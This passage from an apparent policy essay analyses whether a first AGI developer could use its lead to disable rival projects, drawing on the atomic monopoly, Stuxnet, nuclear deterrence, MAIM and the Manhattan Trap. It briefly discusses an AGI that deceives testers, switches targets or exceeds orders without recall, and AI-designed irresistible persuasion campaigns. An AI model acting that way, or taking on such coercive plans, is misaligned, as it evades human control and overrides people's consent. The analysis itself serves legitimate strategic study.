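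Control over uranium did not make the atomic monopoly permanent either. During the war the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's known supplies of rich ore. General Groves thought the Soviet Union would struggle to find enough, but it managed by using poorer ore and a great deal of forced labour. Chips may therefore be more like plutonium than Horowitz and Kahn allow, but the similarity helps an AGI leader less than it might seem.

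Chips are a much weaker barrier to running an existing model than to training a new one. In AISI's tests, one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. A rival with stolen weights and few chips could run some copies of the model, but it could not run millions or train a successor quickly.

### How much of the lag can a leader use?

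The time that a leader can actually use is shorter than the lag:

usable time = lag − time to recognise the lead − time to prepare − time to act

The United States knew immediately that it had a lead in the bomb, because nobody else had tested one. Preparing to use that lead took most of the time before the first Soviet test, since the United States did not have 50 bombs until about the end of 1948, roughly 41 months after Trinity. That left eight months to win a war and search the Soviet Union for reactors, which was almost certainly not enough. If the United States had built those 50 bombs in half the time, it would have had about 28 months.

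For AI, suppose the leader needs one month to test its model and become convinced of the result, two months to prepare, and two to act. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table applies them to several lags and to a leader that has prepared in advance.

| Lag in months | Time left after acting | Time left if preparation is already complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
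| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 |

Whether a first mover in AGI has enough time to use its lead depends on where its lag falls within the range that researchers measured in 2026. It made little difference to the United States whether the Soviet bomb came after 49 months or 52, but a plan that takes five months could work if the lag is seven months and not if it is four. A company whose nearest rival was only two months behind would be too late even if it had prepared in advance.

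Accelerating AI progress could help the leader here if its AI did the preparation in days instead of months. It might not help with testing whether the AI was safe, or with anything that depends on people or factories.

People who favour acting early can point out that each month of delay used up about 2 per cent of the American atomic lead but would use up 25 per cent of a four-month AGI lead. A leader that waits until it has AGI to decide what to do will probably decide too late. It would have to plan earlier, when it knew less about what its AI could do and perhaps before it could be sure of being first.

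The same figures also support giving up on the idea of stopping rivals. If recognising the lead and acting on it take longer than the lag, preparation will not help. Fast diffusion also means that there will be more rivals to stop, and that they will recover sooner because their people will still know the ideas after their equipment is destroyed, whereas the United States could have expected a destroyed Soviet plutonium industry to take years to replace.

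So a short lag is a reason to act early only if it leaves the leader enough time for the steps it cannot take in advance. A short lag also strengthens the case for more modest uses of a lead. AISI treats the four to seven months as time for people with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, before others can download models with the same abilities and no safeguards. That plan does not depend on stopping every rival, so it can still do some good if it is only half finished when the lead ends.

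### Secret leads

Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. They may hold a model back because it is dangerous, because they can profit from it privately, or because they do not want competitors to learn from it. An outsider who compares release dates sees:

true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its own back

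Suppose the leader keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally capable model four months after that. The true lag is seven months, assuming the rival releases its model as soon as it is ready. With the invented figures above, the plan would work with two months to spare.

Cryptography offers an example of a long secret lead. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known about both since the early 1970s. Anyone relying on published work would have thought the academics were first. Bostrom thinks such mathematical discoveries may resemble AI more than bombs and rockets do, because they do not require new physical infrastructure.

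Secrecy would also slow some kinds of diffusion, since rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use and may not try to match one they have never heard of. Secrecy is much less effective against spies. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that in 1941, within days of Britain deciding to begin atomic research, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviet Union. The Soviet spy ring also learned of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did. An AI company that kept its best model secret might have a long lead over competitors that rely on public releases, but hardly any over a government that had stolen the weights.

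## Could rival projects be disabled without mass killing?

The United States would have had to destroy cities to stop the Soviet bomb program by force. The leader in AGI might be able to disable rival projects without mass killing, which would largely remove one of the main moral and political objections to acting.

Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could safely disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody killed or injured and almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. He thinks a first strike would then be "a lot more tempting". In a still more extreme case, the leader threatens nobody and instead designs a propaganda campaign for global unity so effective that most people in the other countries want to disarm. If the leader did this to benefit everyone, for example by setting up a fair and representative world government, Bostrom thinks it is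 not clear that there would be any convincing moral objection.

One objection is that people have not really agreed to something if a machine persuaded them with words they could not resist. Critch counts such campaigns as sabotage. Bostrom's examples are about how a leader's temptation changes as the drawbacks of acting on it shrink, and they are not evidence that anyone could build such a button.

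Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes him as saying that this would stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later, whereas using an AI to improve public debate would not. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act would need. He would not want an AGI to do this, because finding every GPU would require it to work in a hugely complicated environment, which would make it needlessly hard to align. In a comment on Critch's essay that another participant attributes to him, he says he chose the phrase to be frank about how scary such acts are, since vague proposals sound less frightening than they should.

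### Which costs would disappear?

An atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have killed huge numbers of people and probably started a wider war. It would also have caused public revulsion and left those who ordered it with great guilt. Disabling a rival AGI project without bloodshed would avoid some of these consequences more fully than others.

Destroying computers would kill far fewer people than the 2.7 million in the Harmon committee's highest estimate, but it might still kill some. The hardware-wrecking robots in Critch's list would avoid harming people only "directly". The same kinds of chips are also used in medicine and science, and some people would probably die if all of them stopped working at once.

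Disabling rival projects without killing anyone could still lead to a wider war, depending on what the leader disables. Bostrom's button disarms armies, so the victims cannot fight back. Burning GPUs would also kill no one at the moment of use, but it would leave every army and nuclear missile in place, so the victims could retaliate. American planners had the same problem in 1949, when the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe even if the planned bombing had succeeded.

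Disabling rival projects without mass killing would provoke less public revulsion, since there would be no bodies to photograph. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (pimpale) quotes President Eisenhower's reaction to the expected death toll of a preventive nuclear war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The post counts political will as part of a decisive strategic advantage, because a method an actor would never use can hardly be decisive. On this definition, a bloodless method could give a democracy an advantage that the bomb did not. People in the attacked countries would still be furious at losing a valuable industry to a foreign power.

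Leaders would also feel less guilty about an attack that killed nobody. This is mostly good, but fear of guilt makes people demand strong evidence before they act. Suppose an attack does an amount of harm C and prevents a disaster that would do harm H and otherwise has probability p. If the attack is certain to work and nothing else matters, it is worthwhile when p is greater than C ÷ H. If C falls by a factor of a hundred, the attack is worthwhile against a disaster that is a hundred times less likely. So a leader who could attack without killing anyone would probably attack harmless projects by mistake more often.

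Even with a gentle method, the leader would be forcing its will on people who had not agreed, destroying their property and violating the sovereignty of their governments. It would also have to keep doing so, perhaps for decades, because the chip factories could make more chips. If a government rebuilt its data centres and put soldiers around them, the leader might be unable to disable them again without killing people.

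A secret method is also hard to use as a threat. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work even when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which opponents could neutralise if they knew about them. The atomic bomb was a public capability, so the United States could at least have tried an ultimatum before attacking. An AGI leader whose plan depended on surprise could not warn its rivals without giving them a chance to protect themselves, so it would have to attack without warning or abandon the plan.

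### Stuxnet

There is a precedent for disabling part of a rival's strategic programme without bloodshed. Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially admitted it.

International inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By the following February, Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that these machines had broken. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually so many in so short a time, and the paper suggested that Stuxnet could explain the difference. A later report by their organisation, the Institute for Science and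 International Security (2011), was more definite, attributing the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet. It also said that Iran had switched off many more.

Stuxnet had a modest effect on Iran's programme. The Iran Times quotes the institute's finding that it delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not stop it or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Press reports in 2012 said that Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear effort by eighteen months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. The officials had an interest in making the operation look successful, so their figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

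The attack may have hurt Iran's reserves more than its output. The institute thought Iran might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type in total. About 9,000 were already in place and about 1,000 had broken in normal use, which would have left enough for another 2,000 to 5,000. Stuxnet used up 1,000 of these. If the estimate was right, the attack removed between a fifth and a half of Iran's remaining capacity to expand with this design.

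Stuxnet worked best while Iranian engineers could blame unreliable machines. But it spread beyond Natanz, and in June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found it while investigating a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Within a few months, independent researchers had worked out that its target was probably Iran's nuclear programme. From then on, Iran knew it had been attacked and could look for further attacks.

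Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a later attack on Natanz, in July 2020, when an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant. Another explosion and a blackout damaged centrifuges there the following April. Well over a decade of sabotage had still not made bombing unnecessary, and Israel and the United States bombed the site in June 2025.

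AGI might do much better than the people who made Stuxnet. They had only the computers and staff of the 2000s to attack a foreign plant, and they wanted to stay hidden, which limited how much they could break at once. But their task was much easier than a pivotal act. They knew where Natanz was and what machines it used, and they had years to prepare. An AGI leader would have to disable every dangerous project, including any it had not found.

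### Is delay enough?

Delaying rivals helps the leader only if something more lasting happens before they recover. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper on competition over superintelligence, describes a scenario in which the side with a large enough lead interferes with its adversaries' AI development while it builds a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. The sabotage only has to keep the rivals behind until the leader has that advantage.

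If AI capability doubles every four months, setting a rival back by a year leaves it three more doublings behind, a factor of eight, provided the leader keeps making its own AI more capable during that year. But many people who favour a pivotal act want to use the time to work out how to make AI safe before anyone goes further. A leader that paused for a year to do this would be no more capable at the end of it, and its rivals would have rebuilt.

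The leader could attack again, but its rivals would learn from each attack. Suppose the first attack delays them by twelve months and each later one delays them by half as long as the one before. The total delay would never reach twenty-four months, however many times the leader attacked, because the sum 12 + 6 + 3 + … approaches 24 without reaching it. If each attack were nine-tenths as effective as the last, the limit would be ten years. But the leader would presumably improve its methods too, so its attacks might not weaken at all. Iran's experience doesn't show whether repeated attacks weaken, because most of the later attacks there used different methods.

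A Stuxnet-sized delay would not be a pivotal act by itself. It could be part of one if the leader had a good use for the extra time and was confident enough that it could finish in time. Two more years in the 1940s would have given the United States more bombs, but not a way to inspect the whole world for reactors. An AGI leader with two extra years might develop a way to monitor everyone's computers, but it would still have to persuade or force other countries to accept it.

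### Should anyone plan for it?

Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that plans to shut down all the others cannot easily keep this secret, partly because its employees leave for other jobs. Competitors who hear of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps for their physical safety, since an attack on a data centre could accidentally hurt the people inside. They will rush to build AGI first and take more risks. The company will also feel pressure to act as soon as it has a powerful technology, before others can close it down or prepare a defence, and will struggle to stop its own staff from acting rashly. Critch also doubts that such a company could recruit and keep the staff it needed.

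*Claim*, a short piece of game theory, supports part of this, though its author admits not checking the results carefully. In its model, two equally capable projects each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively. Doing so may cause a catastrophe that is equally bad for both, and the project that builds a safe AI first gains more than the other. In the simplest version, the winner can immediately control all other AI development, so the world risks catastrophe only once.

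An invented example shows why this could encourage a race. In it, a catastrophe is worth −1, winning is worth 1, the rival's winning is worth 0.5, and each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the rival is already going ahead, staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Joining gives an even chance of winning, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.4.

If the winner cannot stop the other project and both go ahead, the world has to survive two attempts, and its chance of survival falls to 64 per cent. If each project's average payoff is still 0.75 when the world survives, joining is worth 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36, or 0.12, so the second project does better by staying out. A credible plan to shut down the loser therefore encourages the second project to join the race.

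This is not necessarily a reason to avoid such plans. In the example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent whether the second project stays out or is shut down. The plan increases the risk only if racing makes people careless, as Critch expects. If both projects were going to race anyway, shutting down the loser would reduce the risk from 36 to 20 per cent.

People who think a pivotal act is necessary often argue that nobody could defend against a hostile AGI once it existed. In the careful version, the act is necessary if at least one weapon meets two conditions. The weapon must favour the attacker over the defender, or the more intelligent side over the side with more resources. It must also be cheap or inconspicuous enough that governments could not enforce a ban on it. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but making them takes scarce uranium and large, complicated plants, which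 helps explain why only nine countries have them. A weapon that did as much damage but needed only cheap, ordinary materials would meet both conditions.

The attacker can choose its weapon, so it might need only one that defenders could not stop. If there were twenty possible kinds of attack, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being unstoppable, the chance that at least one was unstoppable would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). More capable AI would also keep inventing new weapons, so defenders who were safe against everything the first AGI could design might not be safe against what its successor designed a few months later.

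But real attackers also choose how to attack, and they often fail. Russia could not quickly defeat Ukraine, and German submarines in the First World War did terrible damage to Allied shipping without winning the war. Defenders of the argument reply that most attackers want to conquer a country, not annihilate it, and that a war between AGIs might be different. The reply is fair, but it makes the case for a pivotal act depend on a further assumption about what the AGIs would be fighting for.

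The technology that supposedly makes a pivotal act necessary would also make planning one more dangerous. If attack is easy and defence is hopeless, a rival that learns of the plan has a strong reason to strike first, and may have the means. This strengthens Critch's point about fear.

His alternative, an "AI immune system" suggested in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, has a similar weakness. The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices could shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Different states and companies would each build part of the system, so no single group would have to impose it on the world. In the comment attributed to Yudkowsky, the writer asks who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another participant asked what would happen if the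 system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, and how often the system would shut down equipment by mistake.

Dividing the work among many governments would probably make it more legitimate and less frightening, but it would take time and would still involve coercion. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The argument from attack-favouring weapons is compatible with a coalition of states carrying out the pivotal act, and Critch agrees that humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency. They mainly disagree about whether governments could be ready before somebody builds a dangerous AGI. Governments might be ready if the lag were several years, but if it were four months, they would have to start well before anyone had AGI.

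One reader of the argument for attacking suggested waiting until an AGI has shown that it is hostile, then stopping it before it has gathered enough resources to do much harm. This compromise would spare the harmless projects, but it works only if the AGI shows its hostility before it has those resources and someone is watching closely enough to notice.

### A weapon that has to be trusted

An AGI that carries out a pivotal act might choose another target or pretend to be safe during a test if its developers are mistaken about its goals. An atomic bomb may fail to explode or fall in the wrong place, but it has no goals, so it cannot change targets or deceive its testers. Critch opposes pivotal acts partly because invading other people's property is already risky, and an AGI doing it could also be deceptive or misaligned in ways that people do not understand.

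The United States had to trust its bomber crews, but a crew that disobeyed would most likely have dropped fewer bombs than ordered. An AGI that exceeded its orders could do far more damage than its owner intended, and there might be no way to call it back.

More precise and less bloody methods would probably also need a more capable AI. An aircraft and its crew can bomb a city, but no person or organisation has the abilities needed to find and disable every dangerous AI project in the world without hurting anyone. Yudkowsky argues that no weak AI could prevent everyone else from building AGI, since "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". Critch agrees, and thinks this is why no single group should try.

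A small chance of losing control could therefore outweigh the lives that a bloodless method saves. If using the AI this way added a 1 per cent chance that it would kill everyone, that would add about 80 million expected deaths, roughly thirty times the Harmon committee's highest estimate for an atomic attack. Someone who expects a rival's AGI to be much more dangerous than that might still accept the risk, so this does not show that the act would be wrong. But they would have to judge correctly which of two very uncertain probabilities was larger.

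If tests show that an AI does not stay within its orders, its developer can normally delay using it until the problem is fixed. But a leading developer whose rivals were about to catch up might have to either use an AI it did not trust or give up trying to stop them.

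## What could nuclear-armed rivals do in return?

If an AGI destroyed every advanced chip in Russia and China, both countries would still have their nuclear missiles. The United States faced no such threat in 1948, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and could do little harm to American cities. In this respect, the first group with AGI would be weaker than the United States was then.

According to independent estimates, Russia and the United States each had more than 5,000 nuclear warheads in early 2025, including retired ones, and China had about 600. The other six nuclear powers had about 50 to 300 each.

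An AGI leader that attacked a nuclear-armed rival would have to worry about the weapons it missed. A country has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could absorb an attack and still retaliate. Governments get this capability by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them around on lorries or burying them.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how much a small nuclear force can do. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but invading it would be very dangerous because North Korea might destroy some of the invader's cities. Before nuclear weapons, a country so weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Despite its huge advantage in wealth,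 soldiers and warheads, the United States has not even persuaded North Korea to stop developing its bombs. Fearon concludes that a country made far richer by AGI would still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

### How good would a first strike have to be?

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, about as many as France has, and the AGI leader tries to disable all of them at once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of surviving warheads is 300 × (1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p^300.

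| Chance of disabling each warhead | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even a remarkably successful attack that disabled 95 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads would leave fifteen. If the attack had a 99 per cent chance of disabling each warhead, independently of the others, there would still be a 95 per cent chance that at least one survived. To have a 99 per cent chance of disabling all 300, the leader could fail only about once in 30,000 attempts.

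Missile defence and disabling warheads on the ground could together protect the leader far better than either would alone. If the leader disabled 99 per cent of the warheads on the ground and shot down 90 per cent of the rest in flight, each warhead would have one chance in a thousand of arriving. The chance that none arrived would then be 74 per cent, so the leader would still run a risk of about one in four of losing a city.

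The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each warhead survives independently of the others. A submarine can carry dozens of warheads, and they all survive if the leader fails to find it. The warheads also depend on orders from the same government, so the leader might stop the whole force from launching by cutting the links between that government and its missile crews.

Suppose such an attack has a 90 per cent chance of disabling all 300 warheads and a 10 per cent chance of disabling none. On average, it disables 90 per cent of them. If each warhead instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of being disabled, the average would be the same, but the leader would have almost no chance of disabling them all.

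Cutting a rival's communication links to its nuclear forces would not destroy the weapons. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the leader would have to bomb the rival's missiles or overthrow its government before anyone repaired the damage. Governments have also planned for losing contact with their crews. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has wiped out the government.

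### Could superintelligence defeat deterrence?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an advantage would require superintelligence to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. It might find hidden submarines by combining data from huge numbers of sensors, take over the computers that control nuclear missiles, or design a nearly perfect missile defence.

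Fearon thinks a rival could answer most of these threats even without an AGI of its own. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or program its missiles before launch so that they needed no further instructions. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo. If the oceans became transparent, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

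He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he suspects nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

Fearon's best argument is that the leader could not rehearse a first strike on its real target. The strike would happen once, against forces that move and hide, and thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right. A national air traffic system is also very complicated, but its operators can watch it work every day and correct its faults. An AI could simulate a first strike, but only by using assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check. Fearon also cites a book by Edward Geist, which goes further and argues that finding every weapon among enough decoys may be beyond any computer.

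Suppose the leader's simulations give a strike a 99 per cent chance of success, but the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the simulations contain a mistake that would make the strike fail. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 per cent. Improving the attack plan can raise the 99 per cent, but it does little to reduce the one-in-five chance of a mistake. The builders of the atomic bomb had an easier problem, because they could test one in the desert.

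This argument is convincing if the rival has prepared well, but less so if it still needs time to adapt, because a new class of submarine takes years to build and an AI lead might last only months. A government that did not know it had fallen behind might not try to adapt at all. But the nuclear powers have spent decades protecting their forces against each other, so even a surprised rival would already have some protection.

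The argument also assumes that the leader would rather let its rivals continue than lose a few cities. Some advocates of pivotal acts might accept the loss. Three warheads could kill a few million people, whereas a 5 per cent chance that a rival's AGI will kill everyone amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. Nuclear threats would do little to deter a leader who reasoned this way, or a rival who feared the leader's AGI for the same reason.

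### Sabotage without invasion

Nuclear weapons protect a country better against invasion than against sabotage. Fearon compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. A government would accept a very high risk of nuclear war to avoid losing power, but it might not do so over the loss of some data centres.

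Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, argues in the same collection that there must be some attacks subtle or limited enough to carry almost no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure beforehand where the threshold for nuclear retaliation lies. A cyberattack that killed no one and that the leader could deny would probably fall below it, so the leader might well be able to disable a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects once without starting a nuclear war.

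Keeping them disabled would be harder. A nuclear-armed government could rebuild them, refuse to let inspectors in, and threaten war if the leader tried to make it comply.

The victim might also mistake sabotage for the start of a disarming strike. If it found the software that attacked its data centres in its military networks too, it could fire its missiles for fear of losing them. Fearon considers this kind of fear during a crisis more dangerous than a planned first strike.

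### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival could act before the leader has AGI. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises it as a system in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

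1. A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect to lose their independence if the project succeeds, and perhaps their lives if its builders lose control of the AI.
3. Sabotaging the project is easier than matching it. The rivals can begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, fire missiles at the data centres.
4. Every state knows that the others would do this, so none of them tries to pull far ahead.

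Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this situation. Sabotage is only one part of the strategy they propose. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, and as long as it works, neither side has to strike. Under MAIM, a rival has to notice a dangerous project in time, which may be difficult, and then strike first.

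Even limited damage could erase a lead. If a leader four months ahead lost six months to sabotage and its rivals kept working, it would end up two months behind. A one-year delay would wipe out every lag that researchers measured between leading and open-weight models in 2026.

A rival probably could not do this much damage with small attacks. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large and varied, so a few small bomb or missile strikes would not cripple it. A large enough attack might provoke nuclear retaliation. The reply is that a rival only has to remove the lead, not destroy the industry. Threatening to destroy the rival's own AI projects in return might not deter it. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player who is losing may be happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

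Deterrence could also fail because superintelligence is so valuable. A state that thinks it is worth a hundred times the resources needed to attempt it will try to build it unless sabotage has at least a 99 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. Sabotage may also take few resources, and Mueller notes that an attacker in that position has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail. The result could be a long series of attempts and sabotage instead of the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce.

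MAIM also works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Cities are vulnerable to nuclear missiles because the missiles are so hard to stop, whereas a government can bury its data centres or spread them around the world. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy recommends making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and protect American progress. If this worked, other countries would find it harder to carry out the threat MAIM depends on. Supporters of MAIM can answer that complete protection would be expensive, would slow the leader down and would probably leave some weak point. All of this is true, but MAIM still requires that an attack on the weak point would stop the project.

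*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to making peace depend on threats of preventive war and proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the RAND collection, would have countries first agree on safety and security standards, with inspections and a range of penalties, and threaten an attack only over extreme violations. A government would then know what to avoid, whereas under MAIM it would have to guess which project its rivals might consider too ambitious. But Brundage's proposal requires an agreement, and MAIM appeals to people who doubt that one is possible.

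### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence is valuable enough to justify a race, the race is too dangerous to run. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They ask what else would follow from these assumptions, without trying to establish how powerful superintelligence would be.

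If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. A full-scale attack on the United States would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited one with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The attack would need to destroy only enough to remove the American lead, but it would have to come before the project was finished because, on the racers' own assumption, it would be too late afterwards.

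They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and consider each of them unsatisfactory.

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might keep its progress secret. But the project would use so much electricity, equipment and labour that hiding it would be very hard.
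- Its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win. But then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no spare time to spend on safety.

Espionage could prevent a war by letting the rival keep up, but it would also take away the lead that the race was supposed to produce. Something similar happened in the 1940s, when Soviet spies helped Stalin copy the bomb. Stalin had no practical way to attack the American laboratories, and until 1945 he was a US ally fighting Germany. China and Russia could reach American data centres with missiles today, so his choice to spy rather than attack is weak evidence of what they would do.

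The paper also describes dangers other than war. A superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast to surpass every rival army and AI project, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. If it improved slowly, other states would have time to copy or attack it. If the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

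Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above one-ninth.

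This bar is very low only because of the numbers chosen. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident in its rival. If racing alone were worth 12, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A RAND newsletter reports a study in which a prisoner's dilemma could develop between the United States and China. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control to a similar model and finds that they could make cooperation possible. Which of the two games applies therefore depends largely on how dangerous leaders think winning the race would be.

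Even leaders who take the danger seriously may race if they distrust each other. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would prefer to hold back if it were sure that China would too. The paper therefore puts great weight on inspections that could prove nobody was building a superintelligence.

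Fearon rejects the first assumption, so he sees no need either to race in a panic or to attack. Advocates of a pivotal act cannot easily reject it, because their plan requires an AI that can overpower every other project. If they are right that such an AI is coming, nuclear-armed governments that agree with them have a reason to attack it before it is ready.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

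*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when the prospect of AGI might tempt a state to use force. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in the paper's framework: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, how serious the downsides of each would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

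The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies these variables to three scenarios. It finds that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. These findings are judgements based on a framework, since nobody has ever had AGI.

The second finding is plausible. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over AGI that has not been built and might be less capable than expected. A state that already has AGI knows what the system can do and may have new ways to attack. The United States had an atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, but it had no quick or easy way to stop the Soviet bomb. On the study's variables, an AGI leader that could stop a rival's program without bloodshed would have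 much more reason to act.

According to the passage quoted in Import AI, the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If rivals normally catch up within months, being first probably brings no lasting benefit, and both sides have less to gain from an attack. But both sides will act on what they believe, so Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, while admitting that AI companies have good reason to exaggerate when seeking investors.

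Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to attack an American project. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans do the expensive early work and then copy it, or might think that the US government could not effectively use an AGI built by a private company. Wars between states have been rare over the past eighty years, even though hostility has been common. But Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought that waiting would be worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the race.

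He suggests that a state can discourage such an attack by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to its rivals. It can combine these methods, but they sometimes conflict. For example, protecting data centres makes them harder to sabotage, but rivals who can no longer sabotage them may feel less safe.

A leader planning a pivotal act would find it especially hard to reassure its rivals. Mueller thinks that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. The leader could promise to share the benefits of AGI with all countries that let it shut down their AI projects. But those countries would have to give up their AI first, and if the leader then broke its promise, their nuclear weapons might be the only way they had left to punish it.

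## What changes when the leader is a company?

Truman could threaten or reassure Stalin on behalf of the United States. If a company builds the first AGI, its chief executive will have no such authority. Private firms build the most capable AI today, and none of them has an army or a legal right to attack anyone. A company might still be able to disable its rivals, and fewer people might be in a position to stop it than to stop a government.

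### Who controlled the bomb

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, but private companies did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant and the plutonium, so DuPont never had a bomb that it could use or withhold.

Political control of the atomic bomb was weak at first. Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing what the money would buy, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The orders for the attacks on Japan let commanders drop further bombs as soon as the bombs were ready. Truman stopped this on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and from then on nobody could drop one without his express permission.

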